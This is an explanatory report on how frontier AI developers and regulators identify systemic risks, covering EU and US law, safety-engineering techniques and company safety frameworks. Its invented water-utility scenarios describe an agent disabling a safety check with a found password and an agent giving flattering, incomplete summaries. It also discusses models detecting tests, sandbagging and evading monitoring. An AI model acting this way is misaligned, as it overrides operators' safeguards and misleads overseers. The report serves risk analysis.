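# How developers identify systemic risks from frontier AI models: misuse, misaligned behaviour and the evidence for each

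## What systemic risk identification means

Systemic risk identification means finding out in advance how a highly capable AI model could contribute to large-scale harm. The developers who do this build "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. These models write text and software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Done properly, risk identification produces a risk inventory and a set of written scenarios. The inventory is a working list of large-scale harms with the reason for including each, and the scenarios describe how each harm could come about. Companies began doing this voluntarily, but the European Union and California now have laws on it, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

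### Two legal definitions

The word "systemic" comes from the EU's AI Act. Point 65 of *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build products on a model to their customers.

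Under point 64, the relevant capabilities are those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard moves as models improve. Read literally, "specific to" means that a risk could stop being systemic once the capability behind it became common, even though it would be no less dangerous. Regulators presume that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, this threshold should change with the technology. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), a document that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance, assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

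The definition gives no number of deaths or amount in euros. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal critique, argues that EU legislators left the uncertainty about these models unresolved and built it into the law as a flexible category. The criticism seems fair, though it is hard to see how they could have avoided this altogether.

California's legislators did pick numbers. Their statute, Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, concerns "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

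- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
- evading the control of the developer or user.

New York's legislators originally set their threshold at 100 people. They later replaced it with California's "more than 50", according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another firm's alert, reports that Governor Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026.

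The European and American ideas overlap without coinciding. A model-assisted pandemic fits both. A slow distortion of public debate across many countries could fit the European definition, but it has no single incident in which to count the injured, so it falls outside California's. And the Californian numbers settle less than they appear to, because they fix only how bad the outcome must be. How probable it must be before the risk is "foreseeable and material" remains a matter of judgement. (A further usage can confuse newcomers: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, reserve "systemic risks" for broad social effects such as those on labour markets and human autonomy, and treat weapons and loss of control under other headings.)

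### Identification, analysis and acceptance

One possible entry in an inventory of systemic risks is that a terrorist group uses a model to help build a biological weapon. Identification means deciding whether the entry belongs on the list and describing how the harm could come about: who the group might be, which steps such groups fail at today, and what help the model would provide. Analysis means estimating how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, the two elements that the AI Act combines in its definition of "risk". Acceptance means deciding whether to go ahead with development or release given that estimate. The *Code of Practice* gives each activity its own commitment. Risk managers in older industries divide the work in much the same way, though they usually call the last part "evaluation".

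Separating risk identification from risk estimation matters mainly because developers can correct a poor estimate when new data arrive, but they won't estimate a risk they never identified.

In practice, though, the boundaries are blurry, and probably have to be. A developer can hardly tell whether a risk is specific to frontier capabilities without testing the model, and testing formally belongs to analysis. Analysis can also lead to new entries in the risk inventory. Under the Code, it includes open-ended tests meant to turn up unexpected behaviour, which may well be a new risk, as may an accident after release. The drafters evidently expected this, since they allow the parts of the analysis to overlap and repeat, and they send the developer back to identification after an unacceptable result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds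 the same overlap in techniques that engineers use elsewhere. In a hazard and operability study, for instance, engineers go through a plant's design with prompts such as "no", "more" and "less" (no flow, more pressure), and identify causes, consequences and possible safeguards in the same sitting.

Identifying risks also overlaps with deciding which risks are acceptable. Most frontier developers make that decision using capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they owe stronger safeguards or a new assessment. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds stand in for risk without expressing its probability or severity. If so, choosing which capabilities to watch already determines much of what the developer will later accept. Under the Code, a developer may also treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one, and skip independent external testing, partly because it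 foresees no materially different scenario. The new model must also score no higher on capability benchmarks, apart from minor differences. This requirement makes it less likely that a developer will skip tests it needs, but one that fails to foresee a scenario may still skip some of the tests that might have revealed it.

### Who supplies the harmful aim

Developers sort the entries in their inventories by whether the harm would come from misuse or misalignment. Two invented cases at the same water company show the difference.

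In one, a criminal gang directs an AI model to break into the company's control network so that the gang can threaten to cut off the supply unless the company pays. In the other, an engineer at the company asks an AI agent (a model set up to carry out computer tasks by itself) to install a software update overnight. The update keeps failing a safety check, so the agent switches off the check using an administrator's password it finds in an old file. It then completes the installation, and by morning the pumps have stopped.

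The extortion case is an example of misuse because the gang supplied the harmful aim and the model did as the gang asked. In the overnight case, nobody gave the agent a harmful aim. The engineer wanted a working update, but the agent's behaviour departed from what she and the model's developer intended. This is misalignment, which doesn't require malice or a hidden goal, although the scenarios that worry researchers most involve a model that pursues its own goal and conceals it.

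Legal language does not match this distinction exactly. In the AI Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any foreseeable use outside a system's intended purpose, which would include carelessness, while "misuse" in this report means only harm that somebody intends. California's legislators mention both "malicious uses and malfunctions" in their findings, but the statute's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes covers both, because it depends on whether the system was supervised, regardless of who intended the act. The clause would apply to a criminal who starts an agent and leaves it unattended, and also to an agent that commits the same act unprompted.

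Misuse and misalignment call for different remedies, which is one reason to treat them separately. For misuse, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mainly proposes blocking malicious people's access to dangerous capabilities. For misalignment, it proposes understanding why a system acts as it does and hardening the environments in which it acts. The remedies may also conflict. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a future general AI aligned with people's goals would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle. They are arguing about future systems rather than reporting measurements, but it seems right that a developer cannot rule out misuse just because a model does what its users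 want. Some scenarios involve both misuse and misalignment.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

Both water-company cases require a model that can navigate a network and get past its security controls. This is a capability, meaning something a model can do when someone pushes it to do its best. A test of hacking skill would therefore give the same score for both cases and would not show which one a developer has more reason to fear.

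Propensity is what a model tends to do in a given situation. It is the main factor in the overnight case, because another model with the same skill might have stopped at the failed check and left the engineer a note. In the extortion case, the relevant propensity is the model's tendency to refuse criminal requests. This gives limited protection, since the gang can rephrase the request, disguise its purpose or, if it has a copy of the model, try to train the refusals away.

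Risk also depends on affordances, the things a model's surroundings let it do. The overnight agent could read old files, run commands and act without anyone's approval. If the engineer had kept the password somewhere else, the same model with the same tendency would have produced only a failed update. The gang's model also needed affordances, such as a network connection and tools for running code.

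The Code lists examples of all three as risk sources, meaning factors that can give rise to a risk alone or in combination. The capabilities include offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness" and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. Affordances and other sources include access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users. Affordances may be the easiest to overlook, because they can change without any change to the model. For example, a customer can grant an agent new permissions without the developer knowing. Ziosi and colleagues report that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and give less systematic attention to affordances and the setting in which people use the model.

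### Uplift and marginal risk

Criminals attacked computer networks long before language models existed, so a developer learns little from knowing only that a model could help with an attack. The developer also needs to know the model's uplift, which is how much it raises an actor's chance of success, or the harm done, over a stated baseline. If p₀ is the chance of success with the baseline tools and p₁ is the chance with the model, uplift is either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ / p₀.

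The result sounds different depending on which of these a developer reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that amateurs succeed at an attack once in 1,000 attempts with textbooks and search engines, and once in 100 with a model. The ratio is ten, and the difference is 0.9 percentage points. If 200 groups each make one attempt a year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one every five years to two a year.

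Marginal risk is broader than uplift. It is the total risk with the model minus the total risk under the baseline, counting both probability and severity. In the example, it would be 1.8 extra attacks a year multiplied by the harm of each. It would rise further if the model led more groups to attempt attacks, even with the same uplift per attempt. Marginal risk also applies to misalignment, where there is no attacker to assist. For the overnight update, the baseline might be a tired human contractor or the previous version of the agent.

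Whether a model is judged to add risk depends on the baseline, and developers do not agree on one. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. Comparing each model with the last one can hide a gradual build-up of risk, which Ziosi and colleagues call the "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten successive models increases risk by 10% over its predecessor, each step looks tolerable, but the total ends up at about 2.6 times the starting level.

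SB 53 partly answers this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore use this exclusion to argue that similar information is available in a library, but not that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

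### Why nobody can simply count

Insurers use records of past fires to price home fire insurance. Regulators of dangerous machinery can also set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

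Frontier developers have almost no record of large-scale harm from which to estimate its rate, and waiting for more data will not help much. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n per trial, at the usual 95% confidence level. One model in service for a year without a catastrophe therefore rules out only rates above roughly three catastrophes a year. Thirty such model-years lower the limit to one in ten per model-year, which is still too high to be reassuring. The calculation also assumes that the thirty models and the conditions they are used in are alike, but developers replace models within months, customers keep finding new uses for them, and attackers adapt.

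Developers have plenty of data on small failures because people use their models heavily, but it is hard to draw conclusions about rare, large failures from frequent, small ones. Public incident databases do not solve this problem. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, many of them rely on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain incidents that attracted attention, which are not necessarily the most probable or most severe.

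Policymakers and developers therefore have to make decisions before they have conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. Developers faced a version of it in 2025, when several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The companies had no data on how often this would happen. The Code's drafters similarly invoke the precautionary principle, under which developers should extrapolate from current rates of adoption and technical progress when they identify risks.

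Developers instead combine several weaker kinds of evidence. Rules and published safety frameworks show which harms legislators and other companies thought worth listing. Experts estimate the chances of steps that nobody has observed, and they can all be wrong at once. Written risk assessments lay out an argument premise by premise so that outsiders can challenge it. Controlled tests measure the model itself under artificial conditions. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, can prove that a weakness exists but not that none remains. Incident reports and monitoring provide evidence from real use, but not of problems that nobody noticed or reported.

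Agreement among controlled tests, red-teaming and expert estimates is most informative when their errors are independent, but often they are not. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could mislead testers, red-teamers and any expert who relies on their results, so all three sources could be falsely reassuring for the same reason.

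## How a developer turns a list of harms into written scenarios

The most detailed public instructions for drawing up a risk inventory are in Commitment 2 of the EU's *Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025. The commitment is in the chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. Under Measure 2.1, a developer identifies the systemic risks its model poses, and under Measure 2.2 it writes scenarios for each of them. Measure 2.2 is one sentence long and has no template, so developers have to choose their own technique. Most of the available techniques come from older branches of safety engineering.

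### The Code's legal standing

Signing the Code is voluntary. The binding duties are in the AI Act itself and have applied since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Code gives developers one way to show that they meet those duties until European standards come into effect. A developer that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the Code also informs how the Commission judges those other means, so a developer that does not sign still cannot ignore it.

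The Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". When the Code came out, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described a stronger effect, writing that signatories would enjoy a "presumption of conformity", so that regulators would take adherence as a demonstration of compliance. The official text should carry more weight. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the benefits of signing as a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, so a signatory with a careless inventory could still be breaking the law.

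The Commission lists 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had still not signed at the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Some signatories don't need this chapter, since a company can sign it without building a model that poses systemic risk.

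Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set of requests concerned safety and security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

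### From candidates to systemic risks

A developer following Measure 2.1 starts by compiling candidate risks under five headings: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer must draw on the examples provided, which include major accidents, attacks on privacy, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material, and risks to public mental health and non-human welfare.

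While compiling the list, the developer also has to consult three kinds of information. The first is general information, such as scientific literature, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts or lay people. The second is information about the model and similar models, including accidents and near misses. The third is whatever the AI Office, its scientific panel or organisations endorsed by the AI Office have told developers. For an unreleased model, most of the evidence from real use will come from its predecessors.

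Next, the developer examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk. To be listed, a risk must meet the three conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Six other characteristics count in favour of listing it: it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the number of users, arrives faster than anyone can respond, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to cause disproportionate harm. A pandemic that a handful of people started with a model's help would have nearly all of these.

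The developer then selects the candidates that are systemic. The drafters give no scoring rule and do not say how many of the six characteristics a candidate needs. In doubtful cases, signatories should interpret the appendix in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a candidate risk under public health. It grows with the number of users and may be hard to reverse, but it is unclear whether it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer could argue that much weaker chatbots have the same effect and drop the candidate. A critic could reply that a more capable model holds people's attention better, so the worst cases appear only at the frontier. Both arguments are reasonable, and the developer decides between them despite having a commercial interest in selling the chatbot.

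The AI Office has some check on that choice, because the developer must describe its identification process in a report to the Office and keep track of its key decisions in case the Office asks about them. The report's minimum contents do not expressly include the candidates that the developer rejected, although those would probably be the most useful part for an outsider. The public sees even less, and CSET criticises the Code for requiring published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

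Four risks skip the selection altogether, because every signatory has to include them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents that a model makes easier to cause or more damaging;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
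- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

The drafters define CBRN risk, cyber offence and harmful manipulation in terms of "enabling" the harm, which suggests a person who does it with the model's help. Those definitions therefore mostly cover misuse, while misalignment appears in the definition of loss of control. An agent that breaks into a company's network without anyone asking fits neither heading perfectly. Soares reports that experts saw both risks in the July 2026 incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an AI development platform. The choice of heading matters little as long as somebody writes the scenario, but nobody will write it if the cyber team and the loss-of-control team each assume that the other has done so.

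It is less clear whether threats to fundamental rights always count as systemic risks. Help Net Security reports that the Commission named them alongside the four specified risks when it announced the start of enforcement. But the Code lists fundamental rights as one of five headings for candidate risks, so a developer can consider such a risk and decide that it is not systemic.

For each risk on the fixed list, the developer must also define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

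### Where the risks come from

Appendix 1.3 of the chapter lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances as potential sources of systemic risk. The drafters do not rank these groups and describe the lists as non-exhaustive.

| Source | What the appendix includes |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Help with weapons; persuasion and deception; long-term planning; working autonomously; recognising an evaluation; self-replication; automating AI research; controlling physical systems |
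| Propensities | Disregard for human values; making things up; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; seeking power; colluding with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them |
| Affordances and circumstances | Computing power; the way the developer releases the model; weak guardrails; weak security against theft; the number and motivation of malicious actors; the vulnerability of the people or environment affected |

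Several of these, such as long-term planning or a large number of users, are harmless or even desirable by themselves but become worrying in combination. An agent that can plan weeks ahead, tends to resist correction and works with little human oversight is a plausible start for a loss-of-control scenario, and removing any one of the three weakens it. Taking one entry from each list gives 1,820 combinations, and allowing two capabilities at once would give more. No team will write that many scenarios, so the appendix is more useful as a source of ideas than as a checklist.

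The last row also includes the motivation of attackers and the vulnerability of a society, which a developer has to research separately because nobody can learn about them by testing the model.

When the developer decides what risk is acceptable, it must base its tiers on capabilities, the only one of the three kinds of source that is required. It may add propensities and other measures. The inventory can therefore include a scenario that depends mainly on an affordance, such as a customer's decision to remove a human approval step, even if no tier reflects that decision.

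### What later steps need from a scenario

Under Measure 2.2, the developer writes "appropriate" scenarios for every identified risk, which applies to both the number of scenarios and their level of detail. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing risk. The developer can therefore best decide what a scenario should contain by considering how it will use the scenario later.

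The first step is risk modelling, in which the developer specifies the pathways by which the harm could come about. Many people call this threat modelling, but the drafters avoided the term because it has a particular meaning in cybersecurity. The modelling must build on the scenarios, and "terrorists use the model to make a weapon" is too vague to build on. The modellers need to know who the people are, what they can already do, where they get stuck and what the AI model contributes.

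The scenarios also affect how hard the developer tests. Testers have to "elicit" the model, which means using better prompts, extra tools or further training to bring out what it can do. They must be at least as skilled at this as the misuse actors relevant to the scenario. Clever prompting might be enough to match an amateur with a chatbot subscription, but matching a criminal group with its own engineers would require much more. The rules require state-of-the-art elicitation in any case, so a modest scenario lowers the minimum that a developer must visibly meet but does not excuse weak tests. A misalignment scenario has no attacker to match, so testers rely on a second requirement, which is to match the tools and software that customers are expected to combine with the model.

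Scenarios have their most direct legal effect through the exemption for "similarly safe" models, which a developer can use only if it foresees no materially different scenario. The developer can then skip independent external testing before release, and need not give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also need not send the AI Office updates every six months.

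Besides the condition on benchmark scores, the developer must know of no differences in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could materially increase the risk. That list omits affordances. If the new model is no more capable than the old one but has access to customers' payment systems, the benchmarks will not show that access. The difference has to appear in the scenarios or fall under a general clause about "other reasonable grounds" for concern.

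A second weakness is that a model on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, if the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The old model may then have no written scenarios, in which case the developer compares the new model's scenarios with a set it reconstructs afterwards.

Developers therefore have a lot at stake in a measure that gives them wide discretion. GovAI considers that discretion a problem for biological risk, where differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make evaluations hard to compare. The signatories have been working together on some of the gaps. They discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation at the third meeting of their taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI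 risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

### Working forwards from the system

Safety engineers have worked for decades on how to anticipate accidents, and Ziosi and colleagues review the techniques that AI developers might borrow. An invented example shows how these techniques work. A water utility uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. The agent reads sensor data and service records, decides when crews will service each pump, and issues the work orders. A supervisor approves the plan every Monday.

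In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team combines each of the guidewords "no", "more" and "less" with what each part of the system should do to identify possible deviations.

| What should happen | Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pump gets a yearly service | No | The standby pump gets none | An old serial number makes the agent treat the pump as scrapped | The pump fails to start in an emergency |
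| Crews take one pump out of service at a time | More | Crews take out three in one night | The agent groups nearby jobs to save overtime | Water pressure falls across a district |
| The Monday summary lists postponed jobs | Less | The summary gives only a total | The agent has adapted to a supervisor who likes short summaries | A backlog grows unseen |

The first two deviations could happen with any scheduling software. The third is closer to misalignment, because the agent does something that pleases the supervisor and leaves her worse informed.

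A structured what-if session, or SWIFT, is looser. The team uses broad prompts such as timing and amount, and asks questions beginning with "what if". What if the supervisor is on holiday one Monday? Perhaps the agent waits, or perhaps the plan takes effect by default. If nobody at the utility knows which, the team has found an affordance that nobody chose. (Engineers also use a more general form of structured brainstorming, hazard identification or HAZID, early in a project.)

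In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers divide the system into elements and examine how each could fail, what would follow and which safeguards exist. One element here is a vibration sensor. If it froze and kept sending its last reading, a worn pump would look healthy, though a technician's monthly visit might catch the error. The method suits the sensor, which can fail in a limited number of ways. It is much harder to apply to the agent, because nobody can list every way a language model might go wrong.

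### Working backwards from the harm

A fishbone analysis works backwards from the harm. The team draws a fish, writes the harm at its head (for example, a district has no clean water for two days) and adds possible causes as the bones.

Both pumps were out of action. Crews had opened the main pump for an overhaul that night, and the standby pump did not start because nobody had serviced it for 14 months. The agent had postponed the service five times, each time for a more urgent job elsewhere, and each postponement was reasonable on its own. The supervisor never noticed the repeated postponements because her summary gave only a total.

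On another bone of the fishbone diagram, somebody entered false service records so that the agent would skip the standby pump. That would be misuse, whereas the first explanation requires no bad intent. Both lead to the same outage, so a team that starts from the outage has a reason to look for both.

Applying the guidewords had already produced a missed service, badly timed jobs and a summary that lacked detail, each in a separate row of a table, and working backwards connected them in a chain. The written scenario would set out this chain in order, with its sources: the agent can plan weeks ahead (a capability), tends to leave unwelcome details out of its summaries (a propensity) and can postpone jobs between Mondays without approval (an affordance). It should also record assumptions, such as that the district has no second water supply.

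A water outage in one district is not a systemic risk. It would be closer to one if a model update caused the same fault in agents at 400 utilities, because the fault would then spread along the value chain. Even then, the developer might reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to frontier capabilities, since ordinary software can also postpone a service. A team studying a single utility would probably not reach this question, because its study excludes the other 399.

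Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted their aspect-oriented method from practice in nuclear power and aviation. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, analysts start instead with a taxonomy of an AI system's aspects, such as capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, and trace guided pathways from those aspects to harm. For the maintenance agent, they might start with its power to postpone jobs and ask what that could lead to wherever the model has a similar power. This method seems better suited to a general-purpose model because analysts do not need a full account of what the system is for. It also fits well with the Code's appendix of sources.

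### What the techniques miss in general-purpose models

Engineers developed the classical techniques for bounded systems that behave predictably. Ziosi and colleagues argue that these techniques are harder to apply to frontier models because the models are complex, serve many purposes and interact with their surroundings in non-linear ways, so that a small change can have a disproportionate effect. In HAZOP, for example, a team can apply the guide word "less" to a pump because it knows how much water should flow. But a model that one customer uses to write poems and another uses to schedule maintenance has no single intended behaviour against which to measure a deviation.

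The boundary of the system is also unclear, because customers retrain models, connect them to other products and resell the result. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list these dependencies, which creates blind spots where different companies' products connect. The developer usually studies the model early, but many of the harms appear only after other companies have built on it.

Some causes run in circles. Koessler and Schuett (2023), whom Ziosi and colleagues cite, consider fishbone analysis useful under great uncertainty but unsuitable for risks such as competitive dynamics. Two developers might each shorten their testing because the other has done so. Each decision is then both a cause and an effect of the other, and a fishbone diagram has no way to show this. (Systems-theoretic analysis, which a later section covers, is one attempt to deal with such feedback.)

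Teams using the borrowed techniques also note existing safeguards as they go. In a chemical plant, engineers know from long experience how often a relief valve sticks. Many safeguards for frontier models are new, and developers have little comparable experience with them. A team that strikes out a scenario because "the filter would catch it" may be relying on the least certain part of its analysis. It would be safer to keep the scenario and record as an assumption that the filter works.

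When a possible consequence has no precedent, planners can use scenario analysis. They extrapolate trends for the short term and invent credible futures for the long term. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has run such exercises for AI, with outcomes ranging from gradual adoption to global catastrophe. Such a wide range can suggest harms to list, but it gives little help in choosing between them.

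All these criticisms come from a review of the literature. Ziosi and colleagues did not give several teams the same model and count which technique uncovered the most risks, and a trial like that would be more useful than further argument. For now, the main reason to combine forward and backward techniques is that they fail in different ways. Many developers first need to start listing misuse scenarios systematically, since Ziosi and colleagues also report that most organisations do not.

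### Taxonomies and the appearance of completeness

A team can also start with someone else's list. The AI Risk Repository and the AI Risk Atlas cover AI risks in general, the OWASP Top 10 focuses on security, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the tactics that attackers use against AI systems. Koessler and Schuett recommend such taxonomies because they reduce blind spots and give people from different fields a shared picture of the risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they also warn that taxonomies take a long time to develop and can give a false sense of completeness when no empirical data support them.

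This could happen with the water utility. Most taxonomies would include a category for harm to critical infrastructure. A team could write one scenario about hackers, mark the category as covered and never think of a service that an agent postponed five times, which would leave the inventory incomplete.

Appendix 1 of the Code is also a taxonomy, and the same warning applies to it. The drafters guarded against the problem by leaving the list of sources open and requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. But the Code defines the four specified risks and makes tiers compulsory for them, while a developer has to make its own case for adding any other risk. Most of the work will therefore very likely go into those four.

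Data from real use could correct some of this. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on how people use models and how the models behave could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. But these data arrive only after a model's release, and the first inventory has to be ready before then.

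An easier precaution is to keep better records. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual form, a risk register, which should contain the risks, the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods the team used and every later change. If the developer also records which candidate risks it rejected and why, an outsider can see where the team stopped looking.

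## Which risks developers' safety frameworks include and leave out

Developers seldom publish the risks they rejected, but they do publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a company tracks and what it does at each level of risk. Comparing these frameworks gives a rough idea of which risks each company did not look into. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve frameworks. A framework is good evidence of what a company was willing to promise publicly on a given date, but weaker evidence of what it does, since its staff may study risks the framework omits or neglect some it includes.

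### How OpenAI and Anthropic choose

OpenAI spells out its test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "tracked category" only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm;
- measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
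- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of actor, using tools from about 2021 and no frontier AI;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

Three capabilities meet OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including work on the model's own successors). OpenAI keeps five more as "research categories": long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

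OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons off its main list. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, explains that the company cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers such as access to fissile material remain high. It is sensible to require that a risk be measurable before it can trigger safeguards, because otherwise nobody can tell when the threshold has been crossed. But a risk inventory ought to include dangers before anyone knows how to test for them. OpenAI's research categories partly make up for this, though the company promises much less about them.

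Anthropic has no such checklist. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic leaves its criteria for choosing threat models to the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. However, it commits to covering at least four threats in those reports.

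Two of these threats concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses one threshold if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It crosses the other if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The third threat is misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The fourth is automated research in fields where sudden progress could upset the balance of power. Of these fields, Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research.

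OpenAI's document for regulators lists different risks from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published the document on 28 May to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The newer document includes California's threshold of more than 50 deaths, so an accident that killed 500 people would count there but fall well below the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also addresses statutory definitions in separate documents, so that its own policy can focus on the risks it considers most important.

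*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference research report, has a much broader list of risks, grouped into five areas. Its contributors include people from the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent. The report states that it does not represent any contributor's position, so it does not commit these companies to anything.

| Document | Test for inclusion | Risks listed | Place of misalignment |
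|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "Catastrophic" in the plain sense; detailed criteria left to risk reports | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | One of the four thresholds |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Five criteria, all of them required | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Mostly in research categories; High cyber capability triggers safeguards |
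| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Severe harm, with reference to Californian and EU law | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Under loss of control, with largely exploratory tiers |
| World Internet Conference, research report (November 2026) | Safety evaluations, incident statistics and expert assessments | Misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structure; catastrophic and existential risks | Mainly under catastrophic and existential risks |

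OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track misalignment as a risk in its own right. It requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability internally at large scale, because a model that can break out of a sandbox or evade monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. A critique of the revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that cyber is the only category that triggers such safeguards and expresses moderate worry about the cyber thresholds in particular.

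OpenAI proposes a wider rule under long-range autonomy, which would require a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with High capability in any tracked category. But long-range autonomy is still a research category, and OpenAI describes the rule as a "potential response".

### Starting from a capability or from an outcome

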